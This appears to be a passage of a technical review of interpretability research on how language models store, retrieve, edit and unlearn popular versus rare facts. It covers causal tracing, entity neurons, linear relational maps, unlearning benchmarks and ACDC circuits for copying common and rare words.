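Letting the model reason before it answered raised recall by 20.1 points for rare facts, to about 83%, and by 11.3 points for popular ones, to about 96%. Across the models built for this, reasoning led to correct answers for 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and for at most about 20% of those that were not stored. That pattern fits better with reasoning making stored facts easier to access than with models deriving the answers from other knowledge.

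The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. GPT-2 XL, on which Meng and colleagues based their claim, has 1.5 billion parameters. When tracing finds nothing for a rare fact in a model of that size, the fact is probably missing. In a frontier model, the fact is more likely to be stored but not recalled when the model is asked the question, and tracing a failed answer won't show where it is stored.

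Calderon and colleagues measured only outputs, but a researcher with access to a large model's activations could trace the same rare fact twice, once with the Wikipedia passage that elicits it and once with the question that doesn't. If the middle-layer MLPs supplied the answer in the passage run and had no effect in the question run, the problem would lie in how the question activates them.

Older evidence suggests that models may at least recall popular and rare facts at different paces. Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), in *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models*, converted the activations after each Llama 2 layer into a next-token prediction and measured its distance from the correct answer. The prediction approached the answer in earlier layers for popular PopQA questions than for rarer ones. But each popularity group had only 50 questions, and the researchers chose them by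 popularity, not by whether the model knew the answer. The slower convergence on rare questions could mean that the model recalled those answers more slowly, or that it never reached the right answer on more of them.

### Single neurons and redundant paths

Two 2026 studies looked for more precise locations, and they point in somewhat different directions. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that respond to one person, place or thing. They used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and compared each neuron's activation at the end of the name with its usual level on 399 unrelated prompts. Their score for a neuron is

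score = (mean standardized activation)² / (standard deviation across the prompts),

which favors neurons that respond strongly and consistently. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate entity cell.

In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidate neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. Yona and colleagues tested candidates by reversing and amplifying their activations. Doing this to the Obama cell reduced a normalized measure of the model's recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while the measure for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of 200 candidates, 131 passed a test of this kind.

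They also tried the opposite, replacing a name in a question with "X", giving X the average activation for an entity, and then switching on the right cell. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, a correct answer was among the five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% with the wrong cell or none. The result is somewhat inflated because they chose the best activation strength for each entity.

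The evidence is much weaker outside this model. Its instruction-tuned version kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 passed the suppression test, but the two models share most of their training. The causal effects were weaker in the related Qwen3-8B. Between 33 and 40 candidates passed in each of OLMo-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OpenLLaMA-7B. Switching on the neurons worked for 23 of OLMo's 37 entities, but for only 5 of 40 in each of Llama and Mistral.

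Yona and colleagues chose 200 entities, all of them popular. They began with countries, cities and widely known people, then added the most popular remaining subjects in PopQA. Qwen2.5-7B has about 19,000 MLP neurons per layer, or roughly 530,000 in total, and Wikidata describes far more entities than that. This suggests that the model must represent rare entities differently. It could have a neuron dedicated to Obama, but not one for every schoolteacher, so it would have to represent most people by combinations of neurons.

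Even some of the cells for popular entities may be less specific than their name suggests. The published list assigns one neuron to both Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and another to both Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end with the same word, and the method reads activations at the end of the name. But the Paris cell also responded to "Paris" written in other scripts, so at least some cells track more than spelling.

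A successful neuron test also doesn't mean the neuron stores the fact. Suppressing the Obama cell impaired many facts about him at once, so the cell probably helps the model identify Obama before later layers retrieve his wife's name or his birthplace. This would fit both the cells' early position and the later peak in causal tracing.

Retrieving a fact seems to involve several layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process a name before the model could answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which Merkel's activation needed no further processing. They then tried skipping earlier layers, filling the gaps with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German",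 it didn't need the skipped layers.

Llama 3.1 8B finished processing the name at layer 4.6 on average and Qwen3 8B at layer 8.0. The necessary layers were not all adjacent in 33% of Llama's paths and 79% of Qwen's. When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into later layers, they found a different working path for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended around layers 14 and 18. It isn't clear that the models use them in normal operation, since the researchers found them only by intervening.

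The study used 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, all with correct one-token answers, but did not separate them by popularity, which could plausibly affect redundancy. A model might learn several ways to retrieve a famous fact that appears thousands of times in varied contexts in its training data, but only one fragile way to retrieve a fact that appears twice. Repeating the path search on facts grouped by frequency would test this.

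### Why a successful edit does not confirm a location

Causal tracing became influential partly because Meng and colleagues also used it to edit facts. They changed the weights of a middle-layer MLP, and the model began to give a new answer. This does not prove that the old fact was stored in those weights.

According to Hochman and colleagues' summary of *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023), edits often work best in places other than those that tracing identifies. If tracing identifies layer 17 for some fact and an edit works better at layer 6, the edit's success is little evidence for or against the tracing result.

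An edit can succeed without changing the layer where a fact is stored, because it only has to change the output. Suppose that the model retrieves "Sicily" for Palermo in layer 17. An engineer could make it answer "Sardinia" by changing that layer, by altering an earlier layer so that Palermo's activation resembles Cagliari's, or by altering a later layer so that it overrides "Sicily" before it reaches the output. All three edits would succeed, but the last two would leave the original fact where it was. Hochman and colleagues similarly explain that an edit can succeed at any stage that the computation has to pass through.

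Saynova and colleagues point out that causal tracing may correctly identify where a model recalls a fact even if other weights are easier to edit, so the mismatch doesn't refute tracing either. A claim about where facts are located therefore needs its own evidence, and successful edits to famous facts can't provide that evidence for rare ones.

### Erasing popular and rare facts

Unlearning aims to remove selected facts from a model, such as private information, while keeping the rest. Unlike the localization studies, two recent benchmarks compare popular and rare facts directly. In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built UNLamb from 11,600 PopQA questions ranked by the subject's page views. In the main experiment, they tried to erase either the top 10% or the bottom 10%, about 1,160 facts each, and used the middle 80% to measure damage to other facts.

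LLaMA-3.1 8B could initially answer few of the questions about rare facts, so the study first fine-tuned it on all of the questions. It then compared four methods of erasing facts. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by making the unwanted answers less likely. Gradient difference does the same while continuing to train on the facts to keep. Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of each unwanted answer relative to the original model, and representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the internal activations for those facts toward a random direction. The table gives the share of the correct answer's words that the model still produced.

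| Method | Rare facts to erase | Other facts, after erasing rare | Popular facts to erase | Other facts, after erasing popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| NPO | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| RMU | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The results only partly support Borisiuk and colleagues' conclusion that popular facts are harder to remove and that removing them does more damage. Gradient difference and RMU erased less of the popular set than of the rare set, but gradient ascent and NPO erased considerably more. These last two methods also did more damage when the targets were popular, partly because they erased more. With NPO, each point of forgetting came with a loss of about a quarter of a point on other facts, whether the targets were rare or popular.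 With gradient ascent, the loss was 0.36 points for rare targets and 0.72 for popular ones.

The pattern is even less clear in a gentler run, with 15% of the facts to erase and a third of the learning rate. Gradient ascent cut the score on popular facts from 1.00 to 0.50 and left other facts at 0.84. The same setting barely lowered the score on rare facts, from 0.97 to 0.94. In Gemma 7B, however, popular facts were harder to erase. Gradient ascent lowered their score only from 0.91 to 0.85, while the score on rare facts fell from 0.46 to 0.25.

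Fine-tuning could explain some of this inconsistency. It gave LLaMA almost perfect scores on both groups, but the model had only just learned most of the rare facts and already knew many of the popular ones. The same team separated these cases in a second benchmark, DUET. In *Anatomy of Unlearning* (2026), Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues started from 28,600 facts that LLaMA-3.1-8B could already answer approximately. They measured a fact's popularity by the number of Wikipedia links for its subject and object. They then had the model unlearn the most or least popular 5% of facts about cities, 482 in each group. They did this with the released model and with a copy fine-tuned on all the facts.

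The next table gives accuracy before and after gradient ascent, as judged by another language model.

| Model | Facts to erase | Accuracy on those facts | Accuracy on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Rare | 0.58 → 0.37 | 0.84 → 0.67 |
| Released | Popular | 0.92 → 0.80 | 0.84 → 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned | Rare | 0.77 → 0.51 | 0.86 → 0.84 |
| Fine-tuned | Popular | 0.86 → 0.26 | 0.86 → 0.56 |

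In the released model, popular facts were harder to erase. Erasure also lowered the correct answer's average rank among possible next tokens less for popular facts (from 34th to 42nd) than for rare ones (from 9th to 230th). In the fine-tuned model, popular facts were easier to erase, but erasing them badly damaged the model's recall of other facts.

Borisiuk and colleagues report that unlearning sometimes improved the released model's knowledge of popular facts, but this depends on the measure. After gradient ascent, word overlap with the reference answers rose from 0.77 to 0.92, while judged accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Because fewer answers were correct, the higher overlap doesn't show that the model relearned the facts.

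The pattern in the released LLaMA model doesn't hold in Gemma 7B either, where gradient ascent reduced judged accuracy on popular facts from 0.56 to 0.15, while accuracy on rare facts rose from 0.21 to 0.37. Popularity affects unlearning in both benchmarks, but the direction of the effect depends on the model, the method and whether the model was fine-tuned on the facts beforehand. A developer who tests an unlearning method only on famous people can't tell whether it will be more or less effective for private individuals.

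Both benchmarks mainly measure whether the model still answers a question. The Gemini 3 Pro results show that a model can fail to answer a question about a fact it has stored. Unlearning might therefore delete a fact or only block the usual route to it, and the alternative paths in Llama and Qwen make the second possibility hard to dismiss. A stricter test would give the unlearned model the Wikipedia passage that leads up to each fact and check whether it supplies the missing name, which would show that the fact had survived.

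## Linear structure and how often facts appear in training

A model uses many nonlinear layers to get from "France" to "Paris", but Hernandez and colleagues found that, for many relations, one matrix multiplication and one vector addition approximate the layers' combined effect well. They call such a map a linear relational embedding. Merullo and colleagues later found that these maps work best for relations whose facts appear often in the training text, though it is less clear that rarity itself makes them fail.

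### One map for every country

Let *s* be the activation at the last token of a country's name, and *c* the surrounding prompt, such as "The capital of France is". The remaining layers turn *s* into a final activation, *F*(*s*, *c*), which determines the next token. The claim is that

*F*(*s*, *c*) ≈ *Ws* + *b*,

with the same matrix *W* and the same vector *b* for every country. Another relation, such as currency, has its own *W* and *b*.

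To estimate *W*, Hernandez and colleagues compute the model's Jacobian, which measures how much each number in the final activation changes when each number in *s* changes slightly. The Jacobian at France also works for Japan if *F* is nearly linear, but is useful only for activations close to France's if *F* is strongly curved. They average the Jacobians for eight countries, each time giving the model the other seven countries and their capitals as examples, and set *b* to the average of *F*(*s*, *c*) − *Ws*. The changes predicted by the resulting *W* are too small. For capitals, the real change from one country to another is about four times the prediction, so they multiply *W* by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J, in every relation).

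They then score the map in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which *Ws* + *b* gives the same next token as the full model. For capitals in GPT-J, it is 88%. Causality measures whether the map can be run backwards to change an answer. To make the model answer "Tokyo" for France, the researcher calculates

Δ*s* = *W*⁻¹(*o*_Japan − *o*_France),

where each *o* is the final activation for that country, and adds Δ*s* to France's activation. The edit succeeds if the model's top prediction becomes "Tokyo". This worked 99% of the time for capitals. In practice, the inverse uses only the strongest directions of *W*, because the weak ones mostly add noise. The capitals test is also small, since only 16 of the 24 countries remain after eight go into the fit.

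Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the 47 relations. It was only 6% for companies and their CEOs, although GPT-J could name dozens of CEOs correctly. Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the worst relations tended to have people or companies as answers, and suggested that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at one layer. Their own scores for GPT-J fit this only loosely:

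| Relation | Possible answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country → capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Person → native language | 30 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Product → company | 30 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Star → constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Person → university | 69 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Company → CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The relation for stars has about as many possible answers as the one for native languages, but a much lower causality score. The university scores may be too high, because many answers begin with "University of" and both scores check only the first token. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) notes the same limit and proposes inverting the map to find a direction among the subject's activations instead of predicting the answer's activation.

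### Maps work better for frequent facts

Merullo and colleagues tested whether frequency explains the differences. They fitted maps for 25 factual relations in GPT-J and in two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters. They fitted the OLMo maps at eight points in training and compared each one with how often the relation's subjects and answers had appeared together by then. For GPT-J, they used counts from the whole Pile. They relied mainly on causality, because a model early in training can score well on faithfulness by giving the same answer to everything.

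Causality correlated at 0.82 with the average (log) number of times the subject and answer appeared together in a relation. The correlation was 0.66 for mentions of the subject alone and 0.59 for mentions of the answer alone. How often "France" and "Paris" appear together, for example, seems to matter more than how often either is mentioned.

Merullo and colleagues also found that mean causality exceeded 0.9 once the average number of co-occurrences passed 1,097 for GPT-J, 1,998 for OLMo-7B and 4,447 for OLMo-1B. Relations above these thresholds very likely had a good map even at the earliest point in training. The threshold was highest for the smallest model, which might be an effect of size, but three models are too few to tell.

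That early result is the best evidence that frequency matters. If linear structure depended only on the amount of training, common relations would not have it after 41 billion tokens while the star relation still scored poorly after 2 trillion. But the frequent relations also differ from the rare ones in other ways. Of five relations the study highlights, the two with the best maps in the finished models were countries' largest cities and currencies, and the worst were company CEOs and stars. Countries are a small, familiar group with many well-documented properties, and any of these could help a linear map.

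Twenty-five relations are also a small sample. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.63 to 0.92 for a correlation of 0.82, and 0.36 to 0.84 for a correlation of 0.66. The advantage of co-occurrences over subject mentions is therefore uncertain. Measuring the same relations at eight points in training adds data but doesn't increase the number of relations.

The biggest problem for rare entities is that the frequencies are averaged over each relation. Suppose a relation has 20 facts, one with 40,000 co-occurrences and 19 with 10 each. Its average is about 2,010, just above the OLMo-7B threshold, although nearly all of its facts are rare. So we can't tell from the correlation whether a map fitted on presidents' birthplaces also works for village schoolteachers' birthplaces. To find out, a researcher could fit *W* on a relation's most frequent facts and test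 it on the rarest ones that the model still gets right.

Linear structure can also appear below the thresholds, where a relation may have a map that works for many of its subjects. For OLMo-7B, stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, roughly 1% of the threshold, but causality was still 44%.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the link between frequency and recall also holds across several languages, from early in training. But it measured only whether answers were correct, so it doesn't replicate the result about linearity.

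### Why frequency could matter

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer a theory of why linear structure arises. They treat a text as evidence about hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a ruler is male. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" leaves that concept open, so the next word could be "king" or "queen". In their model, a concept is linear if switching it always moves the vector in the same direction, so the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".

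They prove that this happens, within part of the vector space, if the model has learned the same odds for the concept in every context that doesn't determine it. Those odds rarely match so closely in real text, so they also give a second argument, based on how training works. When the context makes clear that the ruler is male, "queen" should have a probability close to zero. The model's probabilities depend exponentially on products of vectors, so training keeps pushing the king–queen difference further along the direction that separates male from female contexts. It pushes the man–woman difference along the same direction, so the two differences become parallel in the limit of long training.

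Rare facts could plausibly fall short of this limit, because they appear in few contexts and lead to few updates during training. In an example with three concepts, Jiang and colleagues show that learning from too few kinds of context can leave two concepts entangled, so that neither has one consistent direction. But their simulations still produced linear structure with some contexts left out. The theory also concerns yes-or-no concepts, not maps from countries to capitals, and it doesn't predict any threshold, including one at 2,000 co-occurrences.

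Limited space is another possible reason. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied one-layer models that memorized random facts about 4,096 invented subjects. They proved that a subject's vector can hold all its answers as a sum, with a small network selecting the one that answers the question. The number of dimensions required grows in proportion to *R* log *N*, where *R* is the number of relations and *N* is the number of subjects. When they trained models with too few dimensions, about 80% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject. Smith and colleagues' account of interference implies that such crowding would affect rare concepts first. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues' experiments can't test that, because every fact was equally common.

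### Stars and constellations

The star relation is a good test of the three explanations because the models usually answer correctly. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, far above the relation's causality of 44%. GPT-J answered correctly for about 276 of 362 stars, but only 27% of the edits worked.

Missing knowledge therefore can't be the main explanation. A random guess among 31 constellations would be right about 3% of the time.

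A different mechanism is plausible, partly because many star names contain a form of the constellation's name. Alpha Centauri, for example, is in Centaurus. If the dataset includes many such names, the model could often infer the constellation from the spelling without having memorized it. This would also explain how the model can be so accurate after seeing each pair only about 21 times. Comparing these stars with ones like Vega, whose name doesn't resemble that of its constellation, Lyra, would test the idea.

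Even pure memorization doesn't require linear structure. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a second set of models whose subject vectors stayed fixed at random values. Given enough dimensions, these models also recalled every fact, but a linear readout from the subject vectors did no better than chance, so the facts had to be in the other weights. A model could therefore achieve high accuracy on stars through a mechanism that the linear map would not capture.

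The third possibility is that the constellation is linearly encoded and the method fails to find it. Eight examples are few for estimating a large matrix. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on many more examples per relation, using five pretrained models, to predict the output vector for the answer's first token from the subject's activation. Hernandez and colleagues had reported no linear encoding of these output vectors, but these probes found it. On a benchmark of Wikipedia facts that the models knew, the probes' top prediction was right 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. A trained probe can find information that the model never uses, though, so this result doesn't show that the models compute their answers linearly.

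The edits could also fail simply because they change only the last token of the subject, so later layers can still get information about the original star from its other tokens. Stars are one of only two relations in GPT-J for which causality is lower than faithfulness, as you might expect if the map partly works but the edit leaves some of that information in place. The lateness of the edit can't be the whole explanation, because edits to countries' largest cities worked 99% of the time at an even later layer.

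The evidence rules out missing knowledge as the main cause but doesn't decide between the other two. Training a probe on a few hundred stars, then testing it separately on names with and without a constellation in them, would help distinguish them. If the probe accurately identified the constellation for stars like Vega, the eight-example method would be the more likely cause. If it worked only for names like Alpha Centauri, the linear account would have to be narrowed.

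### Facts that a model knows but can't build on

A model can know a fact without encoding it linearly, and this has practical consequences. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) taught models new facts that depended on old ones. For example, they replaced each continent with a random animal, so European places went with "crab" and Asian places with "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on some of the places, without explaining the rule, and tested whether it chose "crab" for Munich.

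Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well a linear probe could read the original answers from the subjects' activations. Across 70 relations, the probe's performance correlated with success on the new task at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model (they tested 11). The model's recall of the original facts correlated less strongly with that success, at 0.63 to 0.74. When a model chose a wrong animal, the error matched one of the probe's top three answers more often than one of the model's own top three.

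Accounting for how often the subjects appear in Dolma barely changed the main correlation, which stayed between 0.85 and 0.91, so linear readability is not just a stand-in for the subjects' fame. This doesn't contradict Merullo and colleagues' finding that co-occurrences mattered most, because Mehri and Schütze counted only subjects and again averaged over each relation. They also required at least five subjects per answer, which excludes one-to-one relations such as capitals. The study provides better evidence about the effects of linear structure than about its causes.

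### Estimating training frequency from a model

If frequent facts have better linear maps, the quality of a map should roughly indicate how often those facts appeared in a model's training data. This would be useful for models with public weights but secret training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, to estimate frequencies in relations left out of its own training data. The forest's inputs were the map's faithfulness and causality, the model's accuracy and the probability of the correct answer.

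For answers such as "Paris", about 70% of the forest's estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. The average error was a factor of about 8, compared with about 67 when the forest used only accuracy and probabilities. But when estimating how often a subject and its answer appeared together, it barely beat guessing the average. This is surprising because co-occurrence had the strongest correlation with causality. One reason may be that these counts cluster around their average, which makes that guess hard to beat.

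The method also transferred better from OLMo to GPT-J than in the other direction. A forest trained on OLMo estimated 65% of answer counts for GPT-J to within a factor of ten, compared with 31% for guessing the average. A forest trained on GPT-J did so for 49% of OLMo's answer counts, compared with 41% for guessing the average. Such estimates might help show whether a subject area was common in a model's training data, but they are too rough to show whether a particular fact appeared 20 times or 200.

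## Circuits found on common and rare words

Rarity is hard to study through factual recall because models often lack the rare facts. Copying a word from earlier in the prompt avoids this problem because the prompt contains the answer. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used a copying task to test whether models handle common and rare words with different circuits. The circuits found on common and rare words had different connections but mostly worked on each other's words. However, circuits found on common words were up to 11 percentage points less accurate on rarer words than circuits found on those rarer words.

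### How a program finds a circuit

Researchers search for circuits by treating a model as a graph. Its nodes are the MLPs and the attention heads, which are the separate units that make up attention in each layer. An edge connects one node to a later node that takes its output as input. A circuit is a small subset of the model's edges, of which Pythia-1.4B has 80,581.

Wang and colleagues found their circuit for the Mary-and-John prompts largely by hand. Automated circuit discovery leaves the search to a program. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly used ACDC, a method that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs a clean prompt and a corrupted version that lacks the clue to the answer. Starting from the full graph, ACDC works backwards from the output and tests one edge at a time. It replaces the signal that passes along the edge with the signal from the corrupted run, and permanently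 removes the edge *e* if

*D*(*C* without *e*) − *D*(*C*) < *τ*.

Here *C* is the set of edges still in place, and *D* is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the full model and those of the circuit, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A higher threshold *τ* gives a smaller circuit that reproduces the model less closely. For Pythia-1.4B, *τ* was about 0.0006, and the circuits kept around 3% of the edges.

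Edge-level evaluation tests the resulting circuit by sending clean signals through only the selected edges and corrupted signals through all the others. Source-level evaluation is more lenient because it sends clean signals through every edge that leaves a node with at least one selected outgoing edge. If ACDC selects five of a head's 300 outgoing edges, a source-level test keeps all 300 clean, so the circuit's score includes the effect of 295 edges that are not part of the explanation.

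Source-level tests can give a poor circuit a high score. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges shared by the circuits for all five experimental conditions scored 12% at edge level and 97% at source level. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies use source-level tests. The circuit accuracies below are all edge-level.

### One task, four frequency bands

Each copying prompt has five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth word. In a shortened version, the correct continuation of "river lamp coat stone door moon river lamp coat" is "stone". The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with random ones, so there is no pattern to complete. Models are thought to solve such prompts with two kinds of attention head. The first kind records which word came before each word. The second kind, called induction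 heads, uses that record to find the earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it.

All the words in a prompt came from one of four bands, grouped by how often they appear in Pythia's training text. Words in the rarest band appear 1.3 to 4.5 times per million tokens, and those in the most common band 54 to 186 times. Each band had 703 lowercase, single-token words, with the same mix of word lengths. A control condition drew on all four bands in proportion to the words' frequencies. Matching the bands this way removes some of the confounds that come with rarity, but rare words can still differ from common ones in meaning and in the words that usually surround them.

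Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times in each of the five conditions, sampling new words each time. They did this for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. For each model, they used control prompts to choose the threshold, then applied it to every band.

The four larger models copied the right word at least 92.9% of the time in every band. The smallest did so only 30% of the time for the rarest words and 67% for the most common, so its results are harder to interpret. Removing a circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to under 0.5% in the rest, so the circuits contained connections necessary for the task.

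### Different edges, similar behavior

The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges the circuits share by the number found in either. The table shows the average overlap for circuits from the same band and from different bands. The last column shows how well circuits work on other bands, using a measure explained below.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gap | Transfer efficiency |
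|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 | 97% |

The gap is small but statistically significant in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for the rarest words also had more edges than circuits for the most common words, with averages of 2,567 and 2,024 in Pythia-1.4B. These size differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests, although three circuits per band gives little power to detect them. On their own, these results might suggest that models process rare words with partly separate mechanisms.

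The first column of the table shows why that would be premature. Two circuits found in Pythia-1.4B for the same task, using words from the *same* frequency band, shared fewer than 40% of their combined edges. Circuits from one run still worked almost exactly as well on another run's words.

Redundancy can explain this. Suppose either head A or head B is enough to carry the copied word to the output. ACDC tests A first and deletes it because removing it makes little difference. B is now essential, so it stays. With slightly different prompts, the effect of removing A might just exceed the threshold, so A would stay and B could be deleted. The two circuits would then have different edges even though the model works in the same way. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) showed in tiny networks that different circuits can explain the same behavior. As Bayat Makou and colleagues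 summarize it, an exhaustive search found multiple circuits that reproduced a network's behavior without error, and the number of valid explanations grew with the size of the network.

Two circuits can also overlap without doing the same thing, since a head that appears in both may carry different signals when the prompt template changes. Researchers need to test each circuit on the other's inputs to find out whether the two do the same thing.

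Bayat Makou and colleagues use "phantom specialization" for circuits that differ in structure without a matching difference in function. Their main evidence is transfer efficiency. They start with the universal core, the edges shared by all five conditions, then add edges from one condition's circuit and measure how much accuracy rises:

transfer efficiency = (average rise on the other conditions) / (rise on the circuit's own condition).

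In Pythia-1.4B, the core alone reached 12.4% accuracy. Adding the other edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others, so transfer efficiency was 97%.

The paper describes the added edges as specific to one band, but its numbers imply that they were all the circuit's edges outside the core. In all five models, the rise in accuracy on the circuit's own condition equals the full circuit's accuracy minus the core's. The added edges therefore include those shared by two, three or four conditions, which makes high transfer less surprising.

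Removing the less widely shared edges gives better evidence for a common mechanism. In the four larger models, keeping only the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit. Edges unique to one condition seem to be mostly noise, since only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three runs.

A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained for a circuit's own condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to their use of signals from corrupted prompts, because it disappeared when they replaced the removed signals with zeros. But the three largest models hardly worked with zeros, so there was little to compare. With average signals, the advantage in those three models was 5 to 7 points but was not statistically significant. The evidence is compatible with either no specialization or a modest amount.

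### Could the tests have found a difference?

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether their methods would detect separate mechanisms by training ten tiny transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of each prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the final token. Under the other, it had to ignore the earlier text and give a memorized partner for the final token.

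Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling attention heads in the last three of four layers ruined copying but spared the memorized answers, while disabling the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. The researchers ran their full analysis on these six. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −6%, so edges added for one rule did not help with the other. The methods can evidently separate copying from memorized recall when the two use different components, but they might miss a subtler difference, such as two bands using the same heads in different ways.

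Another test swapped activations between two prompts in the full model. The four larger models then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. It made almost no difference whether the prompts came from the same band. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the models represent common and rare words interchangeably.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. In the three smallest models, the reported swap took place after the final layer, at the token where the model makes its prediction. By then the activation already determines the answer, so the swap would succeed even if the models used entirely different mechanisms for the two bands. In the two largest models, only two layers remained after the swap. Comparing same-band and cross-band swaps at the layers where copying takes place would be more informative.

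The main pattern also held on a second task. In a prompt such as "The curtains near the scaffold", the model had to prefer "are" to "is", even though the nearer noun is singular. The researchers used three frequency bands of nouns, matched for length. Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. A circuit's advantage on its own band was at most 1.9 points and was statistically significant only in Pythia-410M. But circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger, so the size difference may be specific to the copying task.

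### What a common-word circuit leaves out

Transfer efficiency is an average over all bands, which hides a large difference between two directions of transfer. The next table gives Pythia-1.4B's accuracy on the copying task, with the four bands grouped into the two rarer and the two more common. Where circuits and words come from the same group, the figure averages each circuit's score on its own band.

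| | Rarer words | More common words |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Circuits from rarer words | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Circuits from more common words | 71.7% | 90.7% |

Circuits found on rarer words worked slightly better on common words than the common words' own circuits did. Circuits found on common words reached only 71.7% accuracy on rarer words. Part of the 20-point difference between the two directions arises because rarer words are harder for every circuit. But the common-word circuits also scored 11 points below the rarer words' own circuits when both were tested on rarer words. The equivalent loss was about 4 points in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and 9 points in Pythia-1B. Averaging the two directions hides most of this loss.

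Even if the model copies all words in the same way, an explanation built on common words can be incomplete for rarer ones. A researcher who tested a common-word circuit only on common words would report about 91% accuracy and have no reason to expect 72% on rarer ones. ACDC may remove connections that make little difference for common words but matter when the signal for a rarer word is weaker. This would be a method failure, one of the three explanations for a weaker result in the tail.

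Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size, because the larger circuits for rarer words contain more of the edges that common-word circuits use. The agreement task fits this account, since its rare-noun circuits were not consistently larger and the common-noun circuits transferred better in four of five models. But extra edges do not always help. When the researchers lowered the threshold for a control circuit in Pythia-1.4B, it grew from 2,097 to 3,770 edges, but its accuracy on the four bands relative to its own condition fell slightly, from 93.5% to 91.3%. Enlarging the common-word circuits to the size of the rare-word ones and repeating the transfer test would show how much size matters.

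The researchers also read off each model's prediction after every layer and found that it settled later for rarer words in all five models. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, it settled about seven layers later for the rarest band than for the most common. Missing knowledge could explain the similar result that Bajpai and colleagues found for PopQA questions, but not this one, because Pythia-1.4B copied 96% of the rarest words correctly. Because of the delay, a tool that reads the model's prediction at a fixed middle layer could find the answer for common words and miss it for rare ones.

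### Weaker copying and rare-token neurons

*Illusion or Algorithm?*, an earlier paper by Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), tested copying by giving Pythia models patterns of random tokens that were unlikely to have appeared in training. The models could continue the patterns, but did so less well when the tokens were rarer. Niu and colleagues argue that this contradicts the description of such copying as a symbolic algorithm, which would work equally well for any token.

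This weakness is hard to see in the later experiment because the task is easy for the larger models. Even on this task, Pythia-1.4B made errors on 4.1% of prompts in the rarest band and 0.6% in the most common. When Bayat Makou and colleagues shortened the pattern, the model's accuracy was 69% for the rarest band and 87% for the most common. Adding two worked examples raised these figures to 96% and 98%. The two papers are compatible if models use one copying mechanism that is less reliable for rare tokens when the prompt provides little context.

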